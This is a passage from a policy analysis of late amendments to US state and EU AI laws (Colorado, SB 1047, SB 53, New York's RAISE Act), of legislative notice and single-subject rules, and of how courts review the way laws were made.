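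Legislators passed a complete replacement, SB 26-189, in the final days of the session, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) notes that the 2024 act will therefore never take effect. The new law drops the duty of care. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reports that it also omits the earlier bias audit requirements and a diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged. That provision was probably the exemption for using AI to widen a pool of applicants "to increase diversity", which had been in the 2024 bill since its introduction.

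Colorado's replacement for its AI Act is mostly a transparency law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that it applies when automated tools "materially influence" an important decision, and that it gives consumers information and certain rights. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

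Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, said the new one protected consumers "while not being onerous" for developers and businesses. EPIC, a privacy group, objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the new law removed important safety and testing requirements. Both descriptions are fair, because an applicant can still find out about an automated decision, but the employer no longer has a general duty to look for bias beforehand.

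The 2026 rewrite clearly weakened Colorado's AI law, but it was much better prepared than its timing suggests. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that a bipartisan legislative committee had recommended the changes, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) describes broad support from both parties. Anyone classifying a particular clause would still need to compare it with the committee's report, because a recommendation to replace audits with disclosure, for example, is little evidence of whether "materially influence" is a workable test.

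### The August amendments to SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, California's first attempt to regulate the most capable AI models, in February 2024. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and later versions added a minimum training cost of $100 million. The bill would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause catastrophic harm, such as a cyberattack on essential infrastructure, and to be able to shut the model down.

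Policy committees in both houses had finished with the bill by early July. On 15 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee released it from the suspense file with major amendments, and the new text appeared on 19 August:

- The state would no longer create a new agency, the Frontier Model Division.
- Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophic harm. The earlier text had required them to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe.
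- False statements to the state would no longer carry criminal penalties for perjury.
- The attorney general could seek financial penalties only if a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

The last change was the most serious because it restricted when the attorney general could seek penalties. If a company had skipped its required safety tests and released a model that caused no harm for a year, the attorney general could have sought a penalty for the missing tests under the July text. Under the August text, he would have had to wait for harm or show that it was imminent. The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" was closer to a clarification, since American courts have applied the "reasonable care" standard to accidents for more than a century, while "reasonable assurance" had no settled meaning in this setting.

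These late changes had received some public scrutiny. Anthropic had asked for several of them in a public letter in July, arguing that the law should punish bad outcomes rather than prescribe methods in advance, and some other experts responded to the letter. But Anthropic was a company that the bill would regulate, and no committee took testimony on the amended text. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, nine days after the new text appeared, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day.

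Wiener said he had accepted reasonable proposals and kept the bill's core. Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, as did several prominent researchers who feared it would discourage companies from sharing models openly. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, continued to support it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, he criticised it for covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that its rules did not depend on whether a model was used in a risky setting. As in Colorado, the governor objected mainly to a choice that had been in the bill from the beginning, while the August concessions had addressed other people's objections.

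### From an expert report to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he would seek advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group published a draft report in March 2025, invited comments for about three weeks and released the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June.

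Wiener had meanwhile introduced SB 53, which at first contained protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and plans for a public computing centre. The Senate passed this version in late May. In early July, three weeks after the final report, Wiener added duties to publish safety practices and report serious incidents. An Assembly policy committee considered the expanded bill later that month, so this was not a late change. But the Senate's committees never examined the new duties, because the Senate had already passed the bill.

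Wiener made a last round of changes on 5 September after talks with the governor's office and others. The table tracks the report's main recommendations through the bill.

| Recommendation | When it entered SB 53 | What became law |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for whistleblowers | February 2025, before the draft report | Protection for employees who work on serious risks |
| Publication of safety practices | July | Large developers must publish a framework and follow it |
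| Reports of serious incidents | July | Reports to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Independent assessment | July, as yearly audits from 2030 | No audits; large developers must describe how they use outside assessors |
| Legal protection for independent safety researchers | Never | Nothing |
| Compute thresholds combined with other measures | September, with a revenue test | Full duties only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |

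The report supported whistleblower protection and the law contains it (first row), but the clause predates the report and so cannot have come from it. The evidence of influence is stronger for the publication and reporting duties, which appeared soon after the final report. Wiener also said that he had drawn on the report.

The September changes clearly weakened the bill by removing the audits. The new revenue test is harder to judge. It spared small companies the full duties, which addressed a common objection to SB 1047. But the working group had advised against general thresholds based on a developer's characteristics, such as its size. A small laboratory can train a dangerous model if it has enough investors. Such a company would still have some duties under SB 53, but would not have to publish a full safety framework.

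Outsiders had eight days to study these changes before the legislature passed the bill on 13 September. That was more than the 72 hours California requires, but it left no time for another committee hearing. Anthropic endorsed the amended bill on 8 September, while several technology trade groups still opposed it and argued for a national standard. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after his veto.

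The expert report probably helped SB 53 become law, since Newsom had commissioned it and could hardly reject a bill that followed its advice on transparency. But SB 53 also required much less of companies than SB 1047. It requires them to explain how they manage catastrophic risks and to keep their promises. It does not impose a general duty to prevent catastrophic harm or require companies to be able to shut a model down. Newsom might have signed a milder bill without any report, so it is impossible to tell from these two cases how much the report contributed.

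### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, near the end of its session. Its sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, wanted developers of the most expensive models to write and publish safety plans, report incidents quickly and hold back models that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

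New York's procedure gives the governor unusual influence over a bill after it passes. The legislature does not have to send the governor a bill immediately, and it often holds hundreds until the autumn or winter. During those months, the governor's staff send sponsors proposed changes. If the sponsors agree, the governor signs the original bill, and the legislature passes a second bill early the next year to make the changes. New Yorkers call the second bill a chapter amendment because every new law becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws.

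Governor Kathy Hochul's staff proposed replacing most of the RAISE Act with language from SB 53, according to press reports in early December. The sponsors resisted some of the changes, and the two sides agreed on a mixture of the two texts. Hochul signed the original bill that month, and the agreed amendment became law in March 2026.

| | As passed, June 2025 | After the chapter amendment |
|---|---|---|
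| Who has the full duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Developers with annual revenue over $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Unsafe models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Safety plans | Publish a plan, with sensitive parts removed | Publish a plan similar to the one California requires |
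| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start | 90 days after signature | 1 January 2027 |

The new coverage test drops some developers and adds others. For example, a start-up that has spent $150 million on computing to train a frontier model but earns only $200 million a year would have had the full duties under the June text, but would not have them now. A large software company that earns $2 billion a year and trains a model just above 10²⁶ operations for $60 million would have the full duties only under the new test. As training becomes cheaper, the second kind of company should become more common, and a fixed spending test would miss more of them.

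The other changes more clearly weakened or strengthened the bill. For a company with revenue just over $500 million, the maximum first penalty fell from about 2% of a year's revenue to 0.2%. Negotiators also removed the ban on releasing unsafe models, the only clause that could have stopped a release. Companies had complained that "unreasonable risk" was too vague, but negotiators could have defined the phrase and kept the ban. The bill was strengthened by a new office that can write detailed rules and collect information from developers, which the June version did not provide for.

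Bores and Gounardes described the resulting law as the strongest of its kind in the country. They had a good case on the speed of incident reporting, since California allows 15 days for most reports. Some AI companies welcomed the similarity to California's law because they could prepare one safety plan for both states. A group of parents had feared this outcome and had urged Hochul to sign the bill without changes. The amendment clarified the law for companies that operate in both states, but overall it left New York with weaker means of stopping a dangerous release.

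Hardly anyone outside the negotiations could comment on the chapter amendment in time to influence it. Companies and campaigners knew that talks were under way and could lobby the governor, but no official draft was open for consultation. The text appeared in January, after the sponsors had promised to pass it. Legislators could in theory have refused, but a sponsor who broke such a promise would have trouble getting the next bill signed.

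Experts had examined much of the borrowed language in California, through a published report and a committee hearing. That scrutiny applies to the duties to publish safety plans, which are almost the same in substance in both states. It does not apply to the new office or the lower penalties, which negotiators worked out for New York, or to the revenue test, which Wiener added to SB 53 after the last committee hearing.

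New York's method has an advantage over Colorado's because Hochul obtained specific promises before she signed, and the legislature carried them out within about three months. Polis signed with only a general understanding that legislators would improve the law, which then took them two years, a special session and a second complete rewrite. Businesses in Colorado spent that time preparing for duties that never took effect.

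The $500 million revenue test first appeared in California eight days before a final vote. New York copied the figure within months, and the draft federal bill that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 also used it. By then, nine months after the test first appeared, experts had had a proper chance to comment on it.

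## Setting notice periods and limits on what may be added

The public had eight days to study the last changes to SB 53, five more than California requires. Legislatures can protect scrutiny of a bill by setting a minimum notice period, as California does. They can also limit what may be added to the bill, usually by requiring additions to concern its subject. Both kinds of rule tend to be weaker in practice than on paper, because the majority that wants a late provision can often waive them.

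### California's Proposition 54

In November 2016 nearly two-thirds of California voters approved Proposition 54, which added a notice rule to the state constitution. Its supporters wanted to stop "mushroom bills", which leaders drafted in secret and then rushed through both houses, as Walters recalls in *CA Bail Reform Bill Stretches The 72-Hour Notice Law*. A bill can now pass only if its final text, with all amendments, has been in print and online for 72 hours before the vote. The house considering the bill can waive this rule by a two-thirds vote, but only after the governor declares an emergency and sends the legislature a letter to that effect, according to Capitol Weekly's *A deep dive into Proposition 54*.

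The main gap is that votes in the first house need no notice. The Assembly's rules apply the notice period only to Senate bills that the Assembly has amended, Capitol Weekly reports. The Assembly could therefore add a clause on AI to one of its own bills and pass it the same afternoon. If the Senate later passed the bill unchanged, the Assembly would have voted on the clause only once, without notice, and Proposition 54 left open whether it would have to vote again. After the rule's first year, Mindy Romero, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, said it should have covered votes in the first house too, according to CapRadio's *Experts Say Prop 54 Offered Transparency But Should Apply To More Votes* (2017).

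Legislative staff have learned to start the 72-hour notice period early by posting a bill's amended text online before the bill is formally amended. Micheli (2025), in *How Is a Bill 'In Print' When It Will Be Amended*, gives the example of a bill marked as amended on 29 August 2022, although its text had gone online at 9.52 a.m. on 27 August. Counting from the first posting, the Assembly could vote from 9.52 a.m. on 30 August. If the 72 hours had run from the formal amendment, they would have ended in September, too late to pass the bill because the session ended on 31 August. Readers had three days with the text, but they couldn't be sure that the Assembly would adopt it.

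Some bills still reach their final form about as late as the rule allows. *Chart of 72-Hour Bills in the California Legislature* (Micheli, 2024) counts the bills subject to the rule on the last day of each session. There were 10 to 25 a year from 2018 to 2024, or 110 in all. The chart has no figures from before the rule, so it can't show whether last-minute bills used to be more common. In 2025 leaders settled several energy and climate bills so late that they extended the session by a day to complete the notice period.

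The rule made no difference to California's two main bills on advanced AI, SB 1047 and SB 53, because the last amendments to each were public for more than a week before the vote. Experts had no more right to a committee hearing on either amended text than they had before 2016.

### The 72-hour rule in the US House

The US House adopted its own 72-hour rule in 2019. It replaced a three-day rule that counted parts of days as full days, so leaders could post a bill just before midnight on Monday and hold the vote just after midnight on Wednesday. The current rule covers bills whether or not they have gone through committee. The 72 hours can start with a draft if the bill introduced is identical, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Availability of Legislative Measures in the House of Representatives (The "72-Hour Rule")*.

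Any member can object if leaders break the 72-hour rule, but the majority can prevent this in three ways: unanimous consent, suspension of the rules (which takes two-thirds) or a special rule that waives the 72 hours (which takes a simple majority) (Congressional Research Service, 2022). A special rule must normally wait a day before the House votes on it, but the House can remove that delay by a two-thirds vote or by adopting an earlier special rule that removes it for later ones (Congressional Research Service, 2019). Leaders who expect a deal on Thursday can therefore have the House adopt this earlier rule on Wednesday, publish the text on Thursday morning and hold the final vote that evening.

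In practice, members get 72 hours unless the majority decides otherwise. The rule has some force when the majority is narrow, because a few members can hold up the waiver by insisting on their reading time. In April 2024, for instance, House leaders waited about three days before the vote on the foreign aid package that contained the TikTok law.

### Reading 1,000 pages in three days

Bills in the US Congress use large type and wide spacing, so a page holds roughly 200 words and a 1,000-page bill about 200,000. At 200 words a minute, one person could read it in under 17 hours. Legislation has to be read more slowly, because a short clause may change the wording of several other statutes. The second column of times assumes that close reading takes four times as long.

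| | 200 words a minute | 50 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| One reader, whole bill | 16 h 40 min | 66 h 40 min |
| Ten readers, whole bill | 1 h 40 min each | 6 h 40 min each |
| One reader, only the tenth of the text that is new | 1 h 40 min | 6 h 40 min |
| Ten readers, only the tenth that is new | 10 min each | 40 min each |

One person would need 66 hours and 40 minutes of the 72 hours in three days to read the whole bill closely. Ten people dividing the text could finish in one working day and spend the other two asking questions. A marked comparison shows what has changed since an earlier version. If only a tenth of the text is new, one person could use it to read the changes as quickly as ten people could read the whole bill.

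When people divide a bill among themselves, none of them reads all of it. If ten people each read 100 pages of a 1,000-page bill, and a definition and the duty that depends on it could be anywhere in the bill, there is only about a one in ten chance that the same person reads both. Related clauses are usually closer together than random placement would put them, but definitions often come at the front and exemptions near the end.

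The value of a marked comparison depends on the version it starts from. If staff compare the final bill with yesterday's draft, a clause added last week won't be marked as new. The last version that experts examined is a better starting point. House committee reports must already include a comparison showing how the bill would change existing law, but it covers only the committee's version. The House can also waive this requirement, which appears in the Rules Committee's *Reference List of Rule and Budget Act Waivers*.

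### The German heating law

A German court once enforced legislators' right to enough time to consider a bill. On 19 April 2023 the government approved a bill to phase out oil and gas heating, although it already expected to change the text heavily. The changes arrived on 30 June, and the Bundestag, the lower house, planned to vote a week later (Rath 2026, *Urteil zum Heizungsgesetz*). A Bundestag committee questioned experts about the amendments on Monday 3 July, but the experts had only the weekend to prepare.

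Thomas Heilmann, an opposition member, asked the Federal Constitutional Court to stop the vote. He argued that the outdated bill and the hurried timetable had violated his right to take an equal part in the Bundestag's decisions (Bundesrat, 2023). On 5 July the court, by five votes to two, ordered the Bundestag not to hold the vote that week.

The judges compared the harm from each mistake they could make, without deciding whether Heilmann was right. If they wrongly allowed the vote, members would lose a debate that nobody could give back to them, whereas wrongly stopping it would delay the law by a few weeks.

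The Bundestag passed the law on 8 September. It adopted the early-July version that its climate and energy committee had recommended, according to the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Gebäudeenergiegesetzes* (2023). Members and outside experts had gained two months to review the text, but it stayed the same. The three governing parties had argued over their compromise all spring and had good reason not to reopen it.

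Heilmann's full case took another three years. On 23 July 2026 the court unanimously rejected it and set no specific limits on the pace of legislation, as Melcher and Krefting (2026) report in *Heizungsgesetz-Urteil*. There is no minimum time for considering a bill, or even an amendment that fundamentally changes it.

In a commentary the same day, Rath (2026, *Gericht gegen Mindestberatungszeit*) called this standard about as low as it could be. By his summary, the judgment requires only that members had the original bill in good time and can somehow take part with arguments at the final vote. He objects that even many specialist members cannot follow a 200-page amendment that arrives a week before the vote. The point about the original bill is especially weak here, because the government knew when it approved the bill that much of it would change.

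The 2023 order now looks like an exception. In March 2025 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to stop a vote on a constitutional amendment, although the applicants said that haste had prevented a proper expert hearing (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2025). In 2026 it also refused the Left Party's request to halt a replacement heating law, according to *Building Modernization Act*, a press release from the gas industry body Die Gas- und Wasserstoffwirtschaft, which welcomed the decision.

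### Whether notice changes votes

There seems to be no published study of whether notice periods change how legislators vote or only make negotiators finish earlier. The heating law comes closest to a test, and the extra time did not change its text. But that is a single case, in which the government had a majority and a deal it did not want to change.

California would be a good place for a proper study. A researcher could record when each bill received its last substantive amendment in the years before and after 2016. If the 72-hour rule only moved the deadline, about as many late amendments as before should now appear just over 72 hours before the final vote. If it discouraged late amendments, there should be fewer of them. The researcher could also test whether the extra time changed votes by comparing how often, before and after 2016, members who had supported a bill in committee opposed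 it after a late amendment.

Even a rule that only makes negotiators finish earlier is useful. If they must finish on Tuesday for a vote on Friday, three days of negotiating time become time for everyone else to read the text. That time may go unused. The state legislators in the field experiment described earlier did respond to information, but researchers had given them a briefing on each bill, while a notice period provides only the text.

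### Subject limits in Congress

Unlike a notice rule, which applies to every provision, a subject limit excludes only provisions that do not belong in the bill. The House's germaneness rule is the broadest such limit in Congress. When a member objects to an amendment, the chair compares its subject and purpose with those of the bill and considers which committees are responsible for each. An amendment on AI in hiring would probably not be germane to a bill on chatbots for children, but a bill that already regulates several uses of AI is easier to extend to another. The House can waive the requirement by adopting a special rule.

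Both chambers also try to keep policy out of spending bills so that policy disputes do not delay government funding. House Rule XXI and Senate Rule XVI bar most of these bills from changing existing law. The rules usually allow "limitations", which forbid spending money on a stated purpose, as Keith (2008) explains in *Examples of Legislative Provisions in Annual Appropriations Acts*.

Barring spending on a law's enforcement can have much the same effect as changing the law. Suppose a federal law requires AI companies to report serious incidents. A clause in a spending bill saying "No company need report an AI incident" would change that law and break the rules. A clause saying "The Commerce Department shall spend no money from this act on enforcing the duty to report AI incidents" would usually be allowed. The duty would remain in the statute, but the department could not enforce it for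 a year.

Neither rule works unless a member objects. Keith also describes several ways around them:

- The House often waives Rule XXI with a special rule.
- It does not apply Rule XXI to continuing resolutions, the stop-gap bills that keep the government funded when the regular bills are late.
- Rule XVI applies when the Senate's spending committee amends a House bill, but not to provisions in a bill that the committee writes itself.

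Almost every spending bill the Senate considers contains provisions that break Rule XVI, according to *How to spot policy riders in appropriations bills* (Wallner, 2018). Senators use these violations in bargaining. If the chair upholds an objection, the whole bill goes back to committee, so when leaders block a senator's amendment, that senator can threaten to object to another offending provision. Wallner lists words common in such provisions, including "notwithstanding", "unless", "determines" and "is amended". Anyone checking a spending bill for AI riders could start by searching for those words near "artificial intelligence".

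The Senate has also stopped enforcing its own limits. In 1995 it overruled the chair on an amendment from Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison and so stopped enforcing its ban on policy in spending bills, which it restored in 1999 by a vote of 53 to 45. In 1996 it set aside Rule XXVIII in the same way. That rule bars conferees from adding anything that neither chamber's bill contained. Congress restored it, starting in 2001, through a rider in an omnibus spending act.

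Since 2007, a successful objection under Rule XXVIII has removed only the new matter, and the House must then agree to what is left. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes. This design is better than Rule XVI because a senator can remove one clause without sending the whole bill back to committee, much as senators removed the AI moratorium in 2025. But Rule XXVIII applies only to conference reports, which have become rare. It did not cover the final agreement on the fiscal 2026 defence act because the negotiators wrote that agreement as an amendment to another bill.

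The House also limits what conferees may add, and it too can set those limits aside. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* records that the House can approve a conference report through a motion to suspend the rules, even after the Speaker has ruled the report out of order, citing a case from December 1974.

### Single-subject rules in the states

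About 40 state constitutions limit each bill to a single subject. Courts enforce these limits, and legislators cannot waive them. In *Johnson v. Edgar* (1997), the Illinois Supreme Court struck down a law that had begun as an eight-page bill on making prisoners repay some of the cost of their imprisonment. The final version ran to more than 200 pages and also covered sex offenders, employers who listen to workers' calls, and a fee on fuel. The state argued that everything in the law concerned public safety, but the court ruled that this subject was too broad to connect its provisions.

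In most challenges, courts apply a more lenient test that requires only a reasonable connection between a bill's provisions and a common subject. A court would probably accept one bill on chatbots, tenant scores and compute thresholds if its title included "artificial intelligence". SB 53 at one point combined whistleblower protections with plans for a public computing centre, and both fitted easily under that heading. In New York the limit covers only private and local bills, so it did not apply to the RAISE Act.

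### France and Brazil

The French constitution allows an amendment at first reading only if it has some link, even an indirect one, to the bill as introduced. After that, an amendment must relate directly to a provision on which the two chambers still disagree, with a few exceptions such as correcting errors. Parliament can reject unrelated amendments. If legislators or the president refer a law to the Constitutional Council before it takes effect, the Council can remove any that remain, including ones that nobody has challenged.

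The Council uses this power often. In January 2024 it removed 32 of the 86 articles of an immigration law because they had no sufficient link to the original bill. Gérald Darmanin, the interior minister, had told the Senate before the final votes that parts of the law were clearly unconstitutional, and the government's allies passed it anyway. A strict court can therefore make legislators less careful, because they can accept a provision to secure a deal and leave the judges to remove it.

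The Council also removed an AI provision in April 2025. France had been testing software that searches camera footage of large events for signs of danger, such as crowd surges and abandoned bags. Parliament extended the test to 2027 in a law on transport security, and the Council ruled that the extension was unrelated to the law. It did not consider whether the software worked or threatened people's privacy. The government then proposed the same extension in a bill on the 2030 Winter Olympics, where cameras at large events were much easier to defend as relevant.

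Brazil bars unrelated additions to provisional measures, a kind of must-pass measure. The president can issue a provisional measure with immediate force of law, but it lapses if Congress does not approve it within 60 days, extendable by another 60. Members of Congress used to add unrelated provisions to these measures, a practice Brazilians call legislative smuggling. The Supreme Federal Court ruled the practice unconstitutional in October 2015, in a case about a clause on accountants' qualifications in a measure mainly about tax breaks for industry. The court left that clause in force and applied its ruling only to later laws, because people had relied on many similar provisions for years.

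### What both kinds of rule let through

Suppose a legislature had strict versions of both rules, with no waivers. It could not vote until the final text had been public for 72 hours, and it could not add anything unrelated to the bill's subject. The table applies these imaginary rules to six late changes from earlier sections.

| Late change | Would the notice rule have delayed the vote? | Would the subject rule have blocked it? |
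|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on state AI laws, House budget bill, 2025 | Yes, because leaders had just revised it | Yes |
| President's power to choose another agency to receive data, Cybersecurity Act of 2015 | Yes, by about a day | Yes |
| Longer deadline for TikTok's owner, 2024 | No | Yes |
| House floor amendments to Colorado's AI bill, 2024 | Yes, until after the session had ended | No |
| Revenue test in SB 53, 2025 | No | No |
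| 10²⁵ threshold in the EU AI Act, 2023 | No | No |

The last two rows matter most for AI legislation. Each contains a number that decides which companies have the heaviest duties, and neither rule would have affected that number. A compute threshold is relevant to an AI bill whatever its value. A badly drafted definition can also pass a subject test. For example, no chair or judge would call the FRONTIER Act's overbroad definition of an AI developer unrelated to the bill.

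The first row shows that public notice doesn't ensure legislators know what is in a bill. The moratorium had been public for 11 days when Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill, and by her account she didn't know it was there. A text can be public for weeks without reaching anyone who both understands it and has a legislator's attention. Highly technical clauses are especially likely to go unread, because few people could explain what they do and most of those people aren't checking a budget bill for them.

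The third row shows a drawback of strict subject limits. Such a limit would have kept the whole TikTok law out of the aid package, including the longer deadline, which was probably an improvement.

### The price of strict rules

A subject limit also blocks useful trades. A strict single-subject rule would have stopped Ames and Boyle from combining the harbour and the dam. It would have blocked both the beneficial and the harmful versions of their trade, because it depends on the projects' subjects and not their costs.

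According to Keith, supporters of policy provisions in spending bills make a related argument. They say that many of these provisions have already been thoroughly reviewed, and that the committees responsible for the subject often ask for them because a crowded agenda has held up their own bills. Reynolds and Hanson's research supports the claim about delayed bills better than the claim about review, since most of the add-ons they studied had earlier counterparts but few had got far in committee. A strict subject rule would exclude both the repair to Louisiana land titles, which a committee aide had checked against maps, and a clause that nobody had checked.

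A strict 72-hour rule would have helped people who wanted no law at all in Colorado, because they could have killed the bill by getting any amendment adopted in the last three days of the session. If an engineer noticed on the final afternoon that a definition of "AI model" accidentally included spreadsheets, the sponsor would have to pass the bill with the mistake or wait until January. Legislators might finish sooner to allow for this, as Californians seem to have done, but somebody will still find errors on the last day.

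An exception for corrections would help, but someone has to decide what counts as one. Replacing 10²⁶ with 10²⁵ looks like fixing a typing error, but it could also be a substantive change. In France, the Constitutional Council can decide, while in the US Congress the decision would usually rest with the majority that wanted the change.

Selective enforcement is the hardest of these problems to solve. When members enforce a rule themselves, they object only to provisions they dislike or want to trade for something. Courts have less reason to be selective, but they can be slow, and somebody has to bring the case. A high threshold for waivers protects the minority from a narrow majority, but it does much less to protect the public from a deal between the leaders of both parties, because an omnibus spending bill that can get through the Senate usually has 60 votes already. California's waiver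 is harder to abuse because two-thirds of a house can shorten the notice period only if the governor has also declared an emergency.

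## Reviewing amendments, challenging procedure and correcting enacted law

A notice period or a subject limit would not have changed the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, because neither rule requires anyone to check the number. A legislature that wants a number checked has to ask someone to do it before the vote. Otherwise, courts and later legislatures can sometimes undo the result, but that usually takes years.

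### Assessing amendments in the EU

In April 2016 the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission signed an agreement on better law-making. The Commission promised impact assessments for proposals likely to have significant effects. The Parliament and the Council made a much weaker promise about amendments. In point 15 of the agreement, quoted in the Court of Justice of the EU's *Czech Republic v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2019), they agreed to assess their own substantial amendments when they consider it "appropriate and necessary for the legislative process". Each institution decides what counts as "substantial". Under the agreement, these assessments must not cause undue delay or limit lawmakers' ability to propose amendments.

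The majority that wants an amendment therefore also decides whether anyone assesses it. A 2018 draft opinion in the employment committee, recorded on Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament, would have loosened that control. It would have allowed a committee to request an assessment with the support of political groups holding 40% of its seats, so a large minority could have insisted on one. Another member proposed deleting that provision.

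No public count seems to exist of how often the two institutions have used point 15, but the available signs suggest they rarely have. A Council of the EU report on its own assessment work, written after the agreement, was still citing a recommendation to reflect on "possible follow-up" to it. Neither institution assessed a costly duty they added to a road haulage law in 2020, although several governments say they repeatedly asked for an assessment. There is also no public sign of an assessment of the AI Act's compute threshold.

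### Five days with a changed threshold

A full impact assessment takes months, which is too long to require for every amendment. A short review is more realistic. Suppose a bill requires safety plans and incident reports from companies whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and on a Friday evening negotiators change the figure to 10²⁵. The legislature's research service then gives two analysts and two outside engineers five working days to review the change. The companies and figures below are invented.

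| Day | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Compare the text with the last version that experts examined; ask the sponsors what the change is for | Only the exponent changed; the sponsors are worried about AI that can carry out cyberattacks |
| Tuesday | Estimate the training compute of models near either threshold | Six companies are above 10²⁶; eight more are clearly above 10²⁵, and five are too close to call |
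| Wednesday | Estimate the cost of compliance; collect published results of hacking tests | About $1 million a year per company; three of the 13 extra companies have models as good at hacking as those of the first six |
| Thursday | Compare alternatives; send a draft to both sides and the companies for factual corrections | Keeping 10²⁶ and adding a test of hacking ability would bring in just those three |
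| Friday | Publish a few pages, with the names of everyone consulted and a list of open questions | Legislators have a weekend to read it |

Tuesday's work is the most technical. Engineers often estimate the compute for pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Predicting each token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 150 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the new threshold. If reinforcement learning added another fifth, the total would be 1.08 × 10²⁵, just above it.

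The reviewers would therefore have to ask which stages of training the bill counts and admit that their estimates are rough. Companies rarely publish N and D, so an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The reviewers should treat anything between 5 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ as uncertain, which leaves five companies too close to the threshold to classify.

By Friday, legislators would know that the amendment adds between eight and 13 companies, at a cost of $8 million to $13 million a year, and that three of these companies make the kind of model the sponsors had in mind. The alternative would cost about $3 million. Legislators might still prefer the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, because companies can dispute the result of a hacking test more easily than a number of operations, and because the other companies may have better models next year.

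Five days is too short for new experiments, an open consultation or a careful forecast. Sponsors may also cite a hurried review as proof that a provision is sound, so the list of open questions matters as much as the findings.

At least one recent law, California's SB 53, left enough time for such a review, with exactly five working days in the eight days between its last changes and the final vote. Colorado's session ended too soon to allow one. In the EU, a review of the compute threshold could have happened only in the three months between the deal and the Parliament's vote, and the Parliament and the Council would both have had to agree to any correction.

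### Courts in the United States

American federal courts do not consider whether anyone examined a provision, and they do little to check whether Congress passed it. In *Marshall Field & Co. v. Clark* (1892), importers argued that the Tariff Act of 1890 was invalid because the signed text lacked a section that both chambers had approved. The Supreme Court refused to check the chambers' journals. It held that when the presiding officers of both chambers have signed a bill and the president has approved it, courts accept that "enrolled" text as the one Congress passed. The justices reasoned mainly that courts owe respect to an equal branch of government and that no statute would be safe if a clerk's notes could invalidate it.

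The enrolled-bill rule later protected a law that the two chambers had passed in different versions. In 2005 the Senate voted to limit Medicare's rental payments for certain medical equipment to 13 months. A clerk's error changed this to 36 months in the copy that went to the House, and the House passed that version. A clerk then changed the figure back to 13 before the president signed the bill. The difference was worth about $2 billion over five years. Courts rejected challenges to the law because the presiding officers had signed the text.

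A rider that both chambers passed is therefore safe from this kind of challenge, no matter how few members had read it. Some state courts will consult legislative journals, but these record votes and amendments and provide little evidence of whether anyone understood them.

### Courts in the European Union

The EU's Court of Justice can annul a law that is disproportionate, meaning that it doesn't suit its aim or goes further than necessary. Judges give lawmakers wide discretion on complex questions. But lawmakers must be able to show the basic facts they relied on, so the Court can examine how they prepared a law.

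The Czech Republic tried to use this test against a 2017 directive that banned certain semi-automatic firearms. The Commission had prepared no impact assessment for it, and the Czech government said that in ten years it had recorded only one offence, an unintentional one, with a weapon of the newly banned kinds. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the EU held that an assessment must "as a rule" take place when a proposal is likely to have significant effects, but that lawmakers may go without one if a particular situation requires it and they have enough information from elsewhere. The Czech Republic lost because the lawmakers had two evaluations of the old law, nine other studies and several consultations.

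The judgment also addresses outdated assessments. The Court considers the information available when lawmakers adopt a law, and it expects them to take account of new findings that emerge during negotiations. An outdated assessment does not invalidate the law if newer evidence supplies what the assessment lacks.

For five years it was unclear whether anyone could fail this test. Then, in October 2024, the Court of Justice of the EU annulled part of the Mobility Package, a set of laws on road haulage, in a case brought by seven governments. Lawmakers had added a duty for lorries to return to their company's base every eight weeks, which was not in the Commission's proposal or covered by the impact assessment. The Court examined the evidence that the Parliament and the Council offered instead.

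| Evidence offered | Why the judges rejected it |
|---|---|
| The impact assessment's description of the haulage market | It described the problem, not the effects of this duty |
| Its analysis of other ways to make hauliers run real businesses in their home country | Those measures did not require lorries to go back |
| The assessment of drivers' right to return home | Drivers can travel without their lorries |
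| An industry letter estimating 80 to 135 million extra kilometres a year | It did not explain the calculation |
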